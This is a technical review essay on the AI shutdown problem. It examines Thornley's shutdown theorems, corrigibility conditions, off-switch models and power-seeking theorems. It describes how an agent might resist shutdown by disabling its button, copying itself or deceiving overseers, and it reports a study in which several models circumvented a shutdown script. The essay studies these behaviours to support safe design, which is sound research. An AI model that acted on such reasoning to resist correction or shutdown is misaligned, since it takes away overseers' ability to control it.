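# Power aversion and neutrality about shutdown timing: which conditions of the shutdown theorems each one breaks

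## The shutdown problem and two kinds of answer

The shutdown problem is a design problem in AI safety: how to build an artificial agent that pursues goals well and still lets people switch it off. An agent here is any system that chooses actions in order to bring about some outcome. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the problem an early formal treatment. The philosopher Elliott Thornley later restated it for a wider class of agents. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for an agent that meets three demands:

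1. It shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button.
2. It does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
3. Otherwise, it pursues goals competently.

Thornley calls an agent "shutdownable" if it shuts down when people want it to. Plenty of existing software qualifies without any special effort. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, has no information about its off switch and no way to interfere with it, so whatever it is trying to achieve makes no difference. The difficulty begins with an agent that knows about the switch and can act on that knowledge. Such an agent could disable the button, build a decoy, copy itself to another server, hide behavior that would alarm its overseers or talk them out of pressing. (Words like "know" and "want" are shorthand in this literature: the agent acts as if it knew and wanted.)

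The second demand bars the agent from causing the button press because, as Soares and colleagues point out, an agent that is eager for shutdown but cannot reach the button might deliberately do harm so that its overseers press it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) drops this ban, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. The third demand is needed because a machine that does nothing satisfies the other two. Also, if the only shutdownable agents are useless, developers may build useful agents that are not shutdownable.

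### Why a goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes the best-known form of the argument, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A machine with the goal of fetching coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the off switch helps it get the coffee. The same goes for curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi. In the usual version of the argument, as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) explains, staying on is merely a means to a wide range of ends, so the machine doesn't need a survival instinct. Versions of this reasoning date back to at least 2008. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a method for testing how AI agents respond to shutdown requests mid-task, still cites it as a reason to expect the problem to be hard.

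The coffee example illustrates a more general idea about power, which is the ability to achieve many different goals. Money is a simple example, since a person can use it for many things. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) note in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that this gives agents with many goals a reason to acquire power. An agent must stay switched on to have any power, because, as Conitzer remarks, an agent that has been shut down has none left. On this view, avoiding shutdown is one instance of seeking power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) illustrates this with an agent in a small network of rooms that it cannot re-enter once it has left. Going right keeps more options open than going left, and going left keeps more open than shutting down, which leads nowhere else.

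Thorstad finds a gap in the argument's step from "staying on would help with this goal" to "the agent will resist shutdown." An agent may have several goals, and some of them, such as respect for what people want, may count against resisting. Thorstad also distinguishes what an agent wants in general from what it wants once asked to stop. A dog may prefer eating something foul to leaving it alone, but prefer to drop it once its owner says "drop it." Likewise, an AI agent might prefer to keep running until it receives a shutdown request, and then treat the request as evidence that carrying on would be a mistake.

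This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks an agent will resist shutdown simply because it has a goal. It helps a designer less, because it relies on the agent caring about human preferences, or at least about the bad outcomes that a shutdown request signals. Thornley starts from the worry that developers may fail to instill the right goals, and the designs that follow are meant to work even if that happens.

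The experimental evidence is mixed. In a study by Schlatter and colleagues that Thorstad reviews, thirteen models were working through a list of math problems when they learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of them (OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When a team at DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. Some of what looked like resistance may therefore have been confusion about conflicting instructions. The models also had a task to finish and no stated reason to stop, so the results are weak evidence of how an agent would behave if it understood the request and had a strong reason to refuse it.

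### Shutdownability and corrigibility

Shutdownability is one part of corrigibility. Soares and colleagues call an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, and they list four requirements. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the damage. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

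They study the button as a small model of corrigibility in which they can write the incentives down exactly, and they say they do not expect anyone to use these designs in real machines. They set five conditions. The agent's utility function (the numerical score it tries to maximize) must give it a reason to shut down after a press, no reason to prevent a press and no reason to cause one. The utility function must also favor building successors and sub-agents only insofar as they too obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its ordinary goal. Thornley's three demands cover all of these conditions except the one on successors.

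*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports two further conditions from Carey and Everitt: the agent must keep a human informed enough to request shutdown when it would be beneficial, and shutdown itself must do no harm. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a proof that no single reward function can satisfy even the original five conditions together across a class of environments in which the agent has, among other things, an off switch and a way to rewrite its own rewards.

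Shutdownability is narrower than corrigibility and easier to state and test, but it leaves out some dangers. An agent could leave its own shutdown button alone and still build a second machine that has no button, so a design can make an agent shutdownable without making it corrigible.

### Trajectories, lotteries and preferences

The literature describes an agent's preferences about shutdown precisely, using terms from decision theory and from reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. Time is divided into discrete timesteps, and at each one the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions up to shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, informally describes it as a possible "life" of the agent. The *trajectory length* is the number of timesteps before shutdown. If an agent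 makes five paperclips at the first timestep, makes four at the second, and shuts down at the third, its trajectory has length two.

Agents rarely know which trajectory an action will lead to, so they choose between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over trajectories. Leaving the button alone might give a 90% chance of a short life and a 10% chance of a longer one, while disabling it might reverse those odds. The probabilities come from the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. A trajectory the agent regards as certain is a lottery with a single outcome.

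Thornley builds the notion of preference from one basic relation, weak preference, which means roughly that the agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another. For any two lotteries X and Y:

- The agent *prefers* X to Y if it weakly prefers X to Y and does not weakly prefer Y to X.
- It is *indifferent* between them if it weakly prefers each to the other.
- It has a *preferential gap* between them if it weakly prefers neither to the other.

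The 2025 paper defines these notions by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference between them if it would choose at random. These definitions suit the shutdown problem because overseers care about what the agent does with its shutdown button and don't need to settle whether it has anything like human desires.

Indifference and preferential gaps are both ways of lacking a preference, and you can't tell them apart from behavior in a single choice. They differ in what happens when one option gets slightly better or worse. If you are indifferent, any such change, however small, gives you a preference. A post by the same author, also called *The Shutdown Problem*, gives the example of two identical envelopes, each holding three dollar bills. If a dollar is added to one of them, you will want that one.

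Unlike indifference, a preferential gap can survive an improvement to one of the options. Thornley describes a customer in an ice cream shop who has no preference between pistachio and mint. When the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, the customer likes it better than plain mint but still has no preference between it and pistachio. These preferences are coherent, but a single scale of scores cannot represent them. Both mints would have to score the same as pistachio, and therefore the same as each other, even though the customer prefers the one with chips.

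The distinction matters for shutdown because an agent that is exactly indifferent between early and late shutdown will start to prefer late shutdown as soon as it finds a slightly better use for the extra time. An agent with a preferential gap between the two may still have no preference after the same improvement.

### Penalizing power, or removing the stake in shutdown

An agent needs both the means and a motive to resist shutdown. Taking away the means would make the agent less useful, because it also needs web access, robot limbs and an understanding of the world for its work. The two approaches compared here, power aversion and neutrality about shutdown timing, therefore target the agent's preferences.

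The first answer is to make the agent averse to power. A designer penalizes the agent for having or gaining the ability to achieve many different goals, or trains it to avoid that ability. Disabling an off switch helps the agent keep that ability, so the penalty should make doing so less attractive. An agent that avoids collecting money, access and copies of itself should also have fewer means of resisting shutdown if it ever tries to. But the agent keeps its original goal, and the penalty has to outweigh any reason that goal gives it to stay on. Soares and colleagues distrust designs of this sort. They compare penalties for deception and for blocking the shutdown button to fitting a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, and they warn that a capable agent would search for ways around the penalty's wording.

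The second way is to remove the agent's stake in shutdown, so that nothing has to outweigh it. One version, utility indifference, adds a term to the agent's utility function when someone presses the button, giving the agent the same utility it would have expected had nobody pressed. The other version gives the agent no preference between lives of different lengths. Thornley calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. Such an agent can still prefer more paperclips to fewer when two lives are equally long, which is supposed to keep it useful. The hope is that it will also be neutral about when it shuts down, meaning that it never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another.

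These two versions answer different questions. Compensation concerns whether the agent minds someone pressing the button now, while POST concerns whether it minds when it shuts down. In Thornley's formal setting, a press shuts the agent down at once, so a press now always means a shorter life than no press, and the two questions seem to be the same. The difference matters once other things can end the agent's life. In futures where nobody presses the button, a compensated agent still follows its ordinary goal, which may well favor a long run over a short one. Such an agent could be indifferent to the button and still go to great lengths to replace a failing battery. POST applies to the length of the agent's life, whatever ends it, but leaves open how the agent ranks two equally long lives when one ends with a press and the other with a power cut.

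The problem can even be stated without mentioning length. The essay *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes an AI that should follow one goal while its button is unpressed and a different goal once someone presses it. Shutting down is presumably part of the second goal, but the essay treats that as a detail. On this framing, the only question is whether the AI tries to influence which goal it ends up with.

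Both kinds of answer must deal with a set of impossibility results. Soares and colleagues, and later Thornley, proved theorems suggesting that agents satisfying some innocuous-looking conditions will often have reason to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button. The theorems apply only to agents that meet the conditions, so to be sure that an agent will leave the button alone, we must be sure that it violates at least one of them. That may not be enough, because an agent can violate a condition without becoming safer, or in a way that makes it useless. Thornley went through the conditions in 2024 and, on a first look, found none that a useful agent could clearly learn to violate and whose violation would clearly help. We therefore need to ask which conditions power aversion, compensation and POST each violate, and whether those violations make the agent shutdownable.

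## The shutdown theorems and their conditions

The three theorems in Thornley's 2024 paper form a single argument. An agent with a preference about whether someone presses its shutdown button will interfere with the button (the First Theorem). An agent discriminating enough to be useful will usually have such a preference (the Second Theorem). An agent patient enough to be useful will sometimes make sacrifices to act on it (the Third Theorem). Thornley states each theorem's conditions in detail so that designers can examine them one by one.

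### The shutdown-influencing state

The First Theorem concerns a deliberately artificial situation, the *shutdown-influencing state*, in which the agent chooses among three actions:

- *Prevent*: it tries to stop people from pressing the button. It then expects a press with probability f.
- *Leave*: it leaves the button alone and expects a press with probability g.
- *Cause*: it tries to bring a press about and expects one with probability h.

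The probabilities reflect the agent's own beliefs and rise in that order, so 0 ≤ f < g < h ≤ 1. One timestep later, either someone has pressed the button and the agent shuts down immediately, or nobody has and it keeps running. The agent's choice affects only how likely each outcome is. If it keeps running, its prospects are the same whether it chose Prevent or Leave. Interfering with the button therefore uses no time, energy or computing power.

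In ordinary circumstances, an agent can lower its chance of shutdown in innocent ways, for instance by working so well that nobody wants to switch it off. Shutdown-influencing states are artificial because they are designed to exclude such cases. An agent that prefers Prevent in one of these states does so only because it wants a lower chance of shutdown.

Thornley calls an agent *shutdown-averse* in such a state if it would reliably choose Prevent, and *shutdown-seeking* if it would reliably choose Cause. An agent that sometimes chooses Prevent at random is neither.

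### The First Theorem

The theorem has six conditions. In what follows, X, Y and Z are any lotteries.

- *Option Set Independence.* If the agent weakly prefers X to Y when choosing from one set of options, it does so whatever else is on offer. An agent that breaks this condition is like a diner who would rather have chicken than fish until the waiter mentions steak, and would then rather have fish than chicken.
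- *Backward Induction.* The agent predicts what it would choose, or get without choosing, at the next timestep after each action and in each resulting state. It uses these predictions to work out which lottery each action gives it. An agent that breaks this condition does not think even one step ahead.
- *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.* The agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in the actions it took in shutdown-influencing states. It can still care a great deal about whether anyone presses the button. An agent that breaks this condition has feelings, so to speak, about tampering itself: it might rank a life in which it left the button alone above an otherwise identical life in which it tampered.
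- *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.* If the agent is indifferent between X and Y, it does not care how a lottery divides probability between them. It is indifferent, for example, between a lottery with a 10% chance of X, 40% of Y and 50% of Z and one with a 30% chance of X, 20% of Y and 50% of Z. An agent that breaks this condition cares about the odds themselves, like a parent who doesn't mind which child gets the last sweet but insists on tossing a coin for it.
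- *Transitivity.* If the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z. An agent that breaks this condition may go round in circles, preferring tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea.
- *Better Chances.* For any probabilities p > q, the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a lottery that gives X with probability p and otherwise Y to one that gives X with probability q and otherwise Y. An agent that breaks this condition might want X more than Y and yet see no point in making X likelier.

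Let P be the lottery the agent expects if someone presses the button, and U the lottery it expects if nobody does. The First Theorem is that, in a shutdown-influencing state, any agent meeting all six conditions will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers U to P, and Cause if it prefers P to U.

The proof begins by showing that the agent does not care how it reached a given outcome. P has three versions, one for each action that might have come before the press, and by the definition of the state they differ only in that action. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation makes the agent indifferent between each trajectory in one version and the matching trajectory in the others. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries extends this to whole lotteries. The same reasoning covers the three versions of U. By Transitivity, an agent that prefers one version of U to the matching P must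 prefer every version of U to its matching P, so we can drop the distinction between versions.

By Backward Induction, the agent then treats its actions as three mixtures of the same two ingredients:

- Prevent gives P with probability f and U with probability 1 − f.
- Leave gives P with probability g and U with probability 1 − g.
- Cause gives P with probability h and U with probability 1 − h.

Since f is the smallest of the three probabilities, Prevent offers the best chance of U. If the agent prefers U to P, Better Chances implies that it prefers Prevent to both alternatives. Thornley assumes that an agent never takes an action when it strictly prefers another available one, so this agent reliably chooses Prevent. If it prefers P to U, the same reasoning shows that it reliably chooses Cause. The proof relies on Option Set Independence throughout, because it compares lotteries two at a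 time while the agent chooses among three.

The strength of the preference doesn't affect this choice. An agent that expects one extra paperclip from staying on will choose Prevent as reliably as one that expects a million, because neither gives up anything by choosing Prevent.

The exact wording of Better Chances also matters. Thorstad restates the condition more loosely, so that an agent that weakly prefers X to Y also weakly prefers the lottery with the higher chance of X. An agent could satisfy that version, strictly prefer U to P, and still be indifferent between all gambles that leave both outcomes possible. It would then have no reason to choose Prevent unless Prevent made survival certain. Thornley's stricter version rules this out. Its "if and only if" is also useful to designers, because it implies that an agent with no preference between U and P has no preference among the three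 actions either. Such an agent is neither shutdown-averse nor shutdown-seeking. But it also has no reason to choose Leave over the other actions, so it might still tamper by chance where tampering has no downside for the agent.

### The Second Theorem

The Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will have a preference between U and P most of the time. If they rarely had one, all of the above would matter little. The theorem needs Option Set Independence, Transitivity and one new condition, *Completeness*, which means that the agent has no preferential gaps. For any two lotteries, it weakly prefers at least one to the other.

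Suppose an agent meets these three conditions and lacks a preference between X and Y. By the theorem, it then prefers a lottery to X if and only if it prefers that lottery to Y, and it ranks a lottery below X if and only if it ranks that lottery below Y. In the proof, Completeness rules out a preferential gap, so the agent must be indifferent between X and Y. Transitivity then implies that its other preferences treat X and Y alike. For example, if the agent prefers an improved X to X, it also prefers the improved X to Y.

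Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts for its users. There are six short trajectories, in which it discovers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 facts, and six long ones with the same six results. To be useful, the agent must prefer more facts to fewer among trajectories of equal length. Pairing each short trajectory with each long one gives 36 pairs. In how many of these pairs can the agent lack a preference?

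Suppose the agent lacks a preference between the short trajectory with three facts and the long trajectory with two. The agent prefers the long trajectory with four facts to the long one with two, so by the theorem it must also prefer the long trajectory with four facts to the short one with three. The agent likewise ranks every other long trajectory above or below the short one. Each short trajectory can therefore tie with at most one long trajectory, so at most 6 of the 36 pairs are ties, and the agent has a preference in at least 30.

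An agent that counts facts and doesn't otherwise care how long it runs has six ties, the maximum, because it ranks short and long trajectories equally when they have the same number of facts. Of the remaining 30 pairs, it prefers the long trajectory in 15 and the short one in 15. Ties become rarer as the agent makes finer distinctions. With 100 possible results for each length, there would be 10,000 pairs and at most 100 ties. Thornley describes this as a trade-off between discrimination and shutdownability.

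These counts don't measure how often an agent would interfere with its button. That depends on which pairs it meets, and an agent that can keep discovering facts will mostly find that more time means more facts. Thornley also concedes that the example is unrealistically precise, since an agent can be useful without preferring more facts in every case. The argument requires only that the agent have many preferences between trajectories of the same length. Given the theorem's conditions, these imply many preferences between trajectories of different lengths, and whether the button is pressed often determines whether the agent gets a short trajectory or a long one. In the 2025 paper, Thornley calls the absence of a preference under these conditions a "knife edge."

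### The Third Theorem

A critic could accept both results but object that real tampering always uses resources. An agent that uses an hour to disable its shutdown button has one hour less for its work. Thornley calls such considerations *resource-preserving reasons* for leaving the button alone. The Third Theorem addresses whether these reasons are strong enough to keep the agent from tampering.

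Thornley now assumes that a number, called a utility, represents how far the agent achieves its goals at each timestep. The theorem keeps Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, and adds *Pareto Indifference*: the agent is indifferent between two trajectories if they have the same utilities at every timestep and the button press comes at the same time. A trajectory can therefore be written as a row of numbers. For example, in ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ the agent gets utility 6, then utility 2, and then shuts down because someone has pressed the button.

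The other new ingredient is *Patience*, a willingness to accept less now for more later. In its simplest form it involves two timesteps with utilities i and j. The agent satisfies Patience for a sacrifice of size e if it has both of these preferences:

1. It prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, j⟩. It will give up e now to gain k times as much later.
2. It prefers ⟨i, j⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩. It will turn down an extra e now to avoid losing l times as much later.

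The general version allows further timesteps before, between and after these two. An agent with lower k and l is more patient, since a smaller future gain is enough to justify waiting.

The theorem covers cases where a button press could replace the second timestep with shutdown. In every such case where the agent satisfies Patience, it has at least one of two preferences. The first is for ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ over ⟨i, shutdown⟩, which means giving up e now to avoid shutdown. The second is for ⟨i, shutdown⟩ over ⟨i + e, j − le⟩, which means giving up e now to be shut down.

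To prove this, compare ⟨i, j⟩ with ⟨i, shutdown⟩. Completeness implies that the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. If it likes ⟨i, j⟩ at least as much as ⟨i, shutdown⟩, the first clause of Patience and Transitivity imply that it prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, shutdown⟩. If it likes ⟨i, shutdown⟩ at least as much as ⟨i, j⟩, the second clause implies that it would give something up to be shut down. An indifferent agent meets both conditions, so it would give something up either to avoid shutdown or to bring it about.

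The fact-finding agent shows how large these payments can be. Let each discovered fact count as one unit of utility, and suppose that the agent sees no difference between shutting down now and spending one idle timestep before shutting down. Suppose also that it would rather find 101 facts at the second timestep than 50 at the first. That is a low standard of patience, because the agent can value later facts at slightly less than half the worth of present ones and still meet it. Its preferences then line up as follows:

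- It prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩, because it is patient.
- It is indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩, because an idle timestep makes no difference to it.
- By Transitivity, it therefore prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩.

So the agent would give up all 50 facts at the first timestep if this let it avoid shutdown at the second and find 101 facts instead. It could put all the effort that would have gone into finding those 50 facts into keeping people away from the button. An agent that valued present and future facts equally would give up as many as 100. The middle step of this chain relies on the agent being indifferent between lives of different lengths, so the argument would fail for an agent that had a preferential gap between them.

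The theorem establishes how much the agent would be willing to give up in order to tamper. Whether it actually tampers depends on how much it would have to give up in practice. Developers could therefore train impatient agents by giving lower rewards for later results, and then make sure that tampering always requires a greater sacrifice than such an agent would accept. Thornley considers this promising but notes that the less patient an agent is, the less useful it can be. A timestep lasts only as long as a single action, so an agent with no patience at all would seem to act at random.

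### The earlier results of Soares and colleagues

Soares and colleagues had already proved something similar in 2015, but only for agents that maximize expected utility. In their model, the agent takes one action, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes a second action. It is scored on its ordinary goal if nobody pressed the button and gets a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody did. They prove that the agent will accept a loss to make a press less likely if this reward is low enough, and to make a press more likely if it is high enough.

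Suppose an honest action is worth 10 to the agent if nobody presses the button, and leaves a 50% chance of a press. Two manipulative actions are each worth only 9 if nobody presses, but one cuts the chance of a press to 10% and the other raises it to 90%. The agent will choose the action that makes a press less likely if the shutdown reward is below 7.75, and the one that makes a press more likely if the reward is above 10.25. Between these values, it chooses the honest action. This safe range exists only because the manipulative actions are worth less than the honest one if nobody presses. As that difference falls towards zero, the range shrinks towards the single value 10, where shutdown is worth as much as carrying on.

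An expected utility maximizer has complete and transitive preferences and ranks every gamble by its average utility. Thornley's theorems are broader, since the First Theorem doesn't require Completeness and so also covers agents that no single utility function can represent. The First Theorem also states when an incentive to tamper leads to actual tampering, whereas the 2015 theorems concern only incentives. The later paper also adds a link between tampering and the qualities that make an agent useful, discrimination and patience.

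### Reading the theorems as a guide to design

The table shows which conditions each theorem uses.

| Condition | First Theorem | Second Theorem | Third Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | yes | yes | yes |
| Transitivity | yes | yes | yes |
| Completeness | no | yes | yes |
| Backward Induction | yes | no | no |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | yes | no | no |
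| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | yes | no | no |
| Better Chances | yes | no | no |
| Pareto Indifference | no | no | yes |
| Patience | no | no | yes |

An agent can escape the First Theorem by breaking one of its six conditions, or by meeting all six and never having a preference between U and P, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. The Second Theorem limits the second possibility. An agent with complete and transitive preferences that are fine enough to be useful will nearly always prefer one or the other, so avoiding the preference in general means giving up Completeness or another of the Second Theorem's conditions. A useful agent that understands its shutdown button and can reach it must therefore break at least one condition of one of the theorems. Thornley adds that we should be no more confident that such an agent will leave the button alone than we are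 that it breaks at least one condition.

Thornley quickly rules out several conditions as ones for a shutdownable agent to break. An agent without Backward Induction or Better Chances could hardly act sensibly. Developers might train a useful agent that breaks Transitivity or Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, but Thornley sees no reason why that agent would treat its shutdown button any better. Breaking one of the remaining three conditions has some promise. Utility indifference, the scheme that compensates an agent for shutdown, breaks Option Set Independence. An agent with no preference between lives of different lengths breaks Completeness. An agent trained to dislike tampering with the button breaks Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, although Thornley doubts that anyone could verify that the dislike was general and strong enough.

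An agent must break at least one of the theorems' conditions to be shutdownable, but breaking one is not enough. Suppose an agent has a preferential gap between two bridge designs, yet prefers every long life to every short one. It breaks Completeness, which the First Theorem doesn't require, so it will still choose Prevent every time if it meets that theorem's six conditions. To help, the gap must lie between outcomes that depend on the button. Similarly, an agent that enjoyed tampering with the button would break Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, but would be worse than one that met the condition.

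### What a request to shut down changes

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes the use of the First Theorem in arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. An obvious reply to those arguments is that people could switch a dangerous system off, and defenders answer that useful agents would resist. Thorstad argues that this answer works only if it is hard to build competent agents that shut down on request in the particular circumstances where their actions would lead to catastrophe. The First Theorem, however, describes an agent that nobody has asked to do anything, including shut down.

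Thorstad therefore adds a step to the shutdown-influencing state. Before the agent chooses among the three actions, a human may ask it to shut down. The relevant preference is then the agent's *conditional* preference, meaning what it prefers given that request. A request can reverse an agent's earlier preference in two ways.

One way a shutdown request can change an agent's preference is by changing its beliefs, because the request is a sign of danger. Suppose shutdown is worth 0 to an agent and carrying on is worth 5, apart from a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that it values at −10,000. On average, carrying on is worth about 4, so the agent prefers to stay on. If the request raises its estimate of the risk to 1 in 100, carrying on is worth about −95. The agent now prefers P to U and still meets all six conditions, so the First Theorem implies that it will help bring about its own shutdown.

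A request to stop also changes what the agent's actions mean, because choosing Prevent becomes an act of disobedience. An agent that respects human preferences will not be indifferent between two otherwise identical lives if it complied with the request in one and resisted it in the other. It therefore breaks Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation as soon as someone makes a request, even if nobody trained it to care about buttons.

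The argument about beliefs draws on the model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which describes a robot that wants to maximize a human's utility but is unsure what that is. A rational human switches the robot off only when this makes the human better off, so the robot lets it happen. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell in which Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18 on average, because Alice will turn down the booking if it would be bad for her.

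Neth uses the same model to show how easily deference can fail. If the value to Alice lies between −10 and 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob gains only 0.5 by asking. If Rob has a 2% chance of mishearing yes as no, or no as yes, the value of asking and abiding by the answer falls to about 39.7, and Rob does better by booking without asking. Neth also points out that some agents may not value information. The theorem that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximize expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs correctly. Perfect updating is computationally intractable, so a realistic agent should have some doubt that it will update correctly. Human error makes deference even less secure. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot facing a human who is not fully rational will leave its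 off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

All of these robots at least want what is good for people, but a defender of the shutdown theorems can point to agents that don't. Suppose the agent that valued disaster at −10,000 instead cares only about paperclips, and the disaster would harm people but leave its factories intact. It may fully believe the warning and still prefer to stay on, because the disaster wouldn't affect anything it values. It also learns from the request that a press is probably coming. It therefore raises its estimate of g, the chance of a press if it does nothing, so Prevent now reduces that risk by more than before.

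An agent can also care about people in the wrong way. Soares and colleagues imagine a system built to maximize people's inner satisfaction but uncertain how to do so. It would gather evidence on whether opiates or stimulants work better. But it would resist any attempt to switch it off to stop it from drugging people, because by its own standard the people who object are mistaken. Its uncertainty makes it open to correction about the means but not about the goal, which its programmers got wrong.

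Thorstad anticipates the appeal to indifferent agents and replies that it needs its own argument. It may well be hard to build an agent that always does what people want, but an agent can fall far short of that and still stop when someone urgently warns it of a catastrophe. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which often disobeys him but is not going to eat him. To argue from the theorems that catastrophe is likely, a defender must show that future agents are likely to be badly confused about human wishes or largely unmoved by them, and the theorems provide no evidence of this. The objection is sound against anyone who cites the theorems as proof that catastrophe is likely.

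This objection carries less weight against the theorems as a guide to design. Both ways a request can change an agent's choice depend on what the agent values, and Thornley lists four reasons why training may not instill the right values: developers may reward the wrong things, agents may learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards, nobody can yet check which lesson they learned, and an agent might begin to work against its developers partway through training. Anyone who relies on the agent to heed a request is assuming that none of this has gone wrong, but the request matters most when something has. Thornley therefore looks for conditions on preferences that are easier to train than good values.

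## How power is measured and penalized

Penalizing an agent's power requires a way to measure it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent each goal as a reward function R, which gives the agent a reward R(s) for each state s it visits. The most reward the agent could collect starting from a state measures how well placed it is to achieve that goal. Its power in that state is roughly the average of this maximum over many goals.

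### Power as average attainable value

The exact definition is:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, R) − R(s)]

- V(s, R) is the total reward that the best possible course of action would collect, starting from s, if R were the goal.
- γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward one timestep away counts for γ times its face value, a reward two timesteps away for γ² times, and so on.
- R(s) is the reward for the starting state. The formula subtracts it because the agent is already there and can do nothing about it.
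- E is an average over a probability distribution of reward functions, which the theorist chooses.
- (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into a weighted average per timestep. Without this factor, the figure would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

The network of rooms in which going right keeps the most options open comes from this paper. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Three of the states then compare as follows:

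- *Shutdown* has no exits. The agent gets the same random reward forever, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2.
- In the *left room*, the agent can stay where it is or step into a second state that it must leave again at once. It gets the better of two random rewards at every other timestep and an average of 1/2 in between. Its power is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.
- In the *right room*, the agent can settle in either of two states. It can have the better of two random rewards at every timestep, which averages 2/3, so its power is 2/3.

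This ranking depends on the distribution. If every reward function in it rewarded only being switched off, shutdown would be the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues therefore consider swapping rewards between states. A reward function that gives 1 to both states in the left room and 0 to everything else favors the left room, but swapping the two rooms' rewards makes it favor the right room. Every reward function that favors the left room has a partner like this, and some that favor the right room remain unpaired. In this sense, "most" reward functions favor the right room.

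Similar reasoning applies to shutdown if the agent maximizes only its long-run average reward, so that only where it ends up matters. If it could settle in shutdown or in any of 100 other states, and rewards were random, shutdown would be the best place for only 1 reward function in 101. The paper illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. Dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible outcomes, so staying alive is better under most reward functions, even among those unrelated to the game's score.

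These theorems cover agents that act optimally in finite environments they can fully observe. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the argument to many suboptimal decision procedures. Neither work proves that such agents would take power from people. The 2019 paper conjectures that patient agents would gather resources at others' expense, but says that nobody yet formally understands when or why this would happen.

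### Thorstad's objections to the power theorems

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad examines whether the theorems support the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He argues that they mostly address whether agents would resist shutdown. That resistance would explain why people couldn't simply switch off an agent that was already trying to take over, but not why it was trying to take over. An agent can keep its options open to benefit humanity or save the whales. Disempowering people might even reduce its options, because it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

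Thorstad also doubts that the theorems identify a lasting danger. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland," a large network of harmless states, each something like counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, most reward functions favor going there over entering either room. Someone who trusts the counting argument must then accept that designers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. The natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would value Dreamland's states about equally because they are so alike. But then the number of states an option contains is a poor guide to whether an agent will choose it, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown relied on that number.

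Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would do if someone rearranged them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If he swapped the values he places on those outcomes, he would rob her, but this doesn't show that he nearly became a robber. A trained agent's values depend on its training, which the theorems do not model.

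The objection about taking over doesn't affect the argument that agents will avoid shutdown, but the other two weaken it. Even if most reward functions favor staying on, it doesn't follow that a trained agent will probably resist shutdown. Turner and colleagues partly concede this when they note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The objections still allow the narrower claim that shutdown is the best outcome only for goals that specifically favor it, and that few of the goals people give to machines do. This is the informal argument from the coffee example, and it relies more on what people want agents to do than on a count of reward functions.

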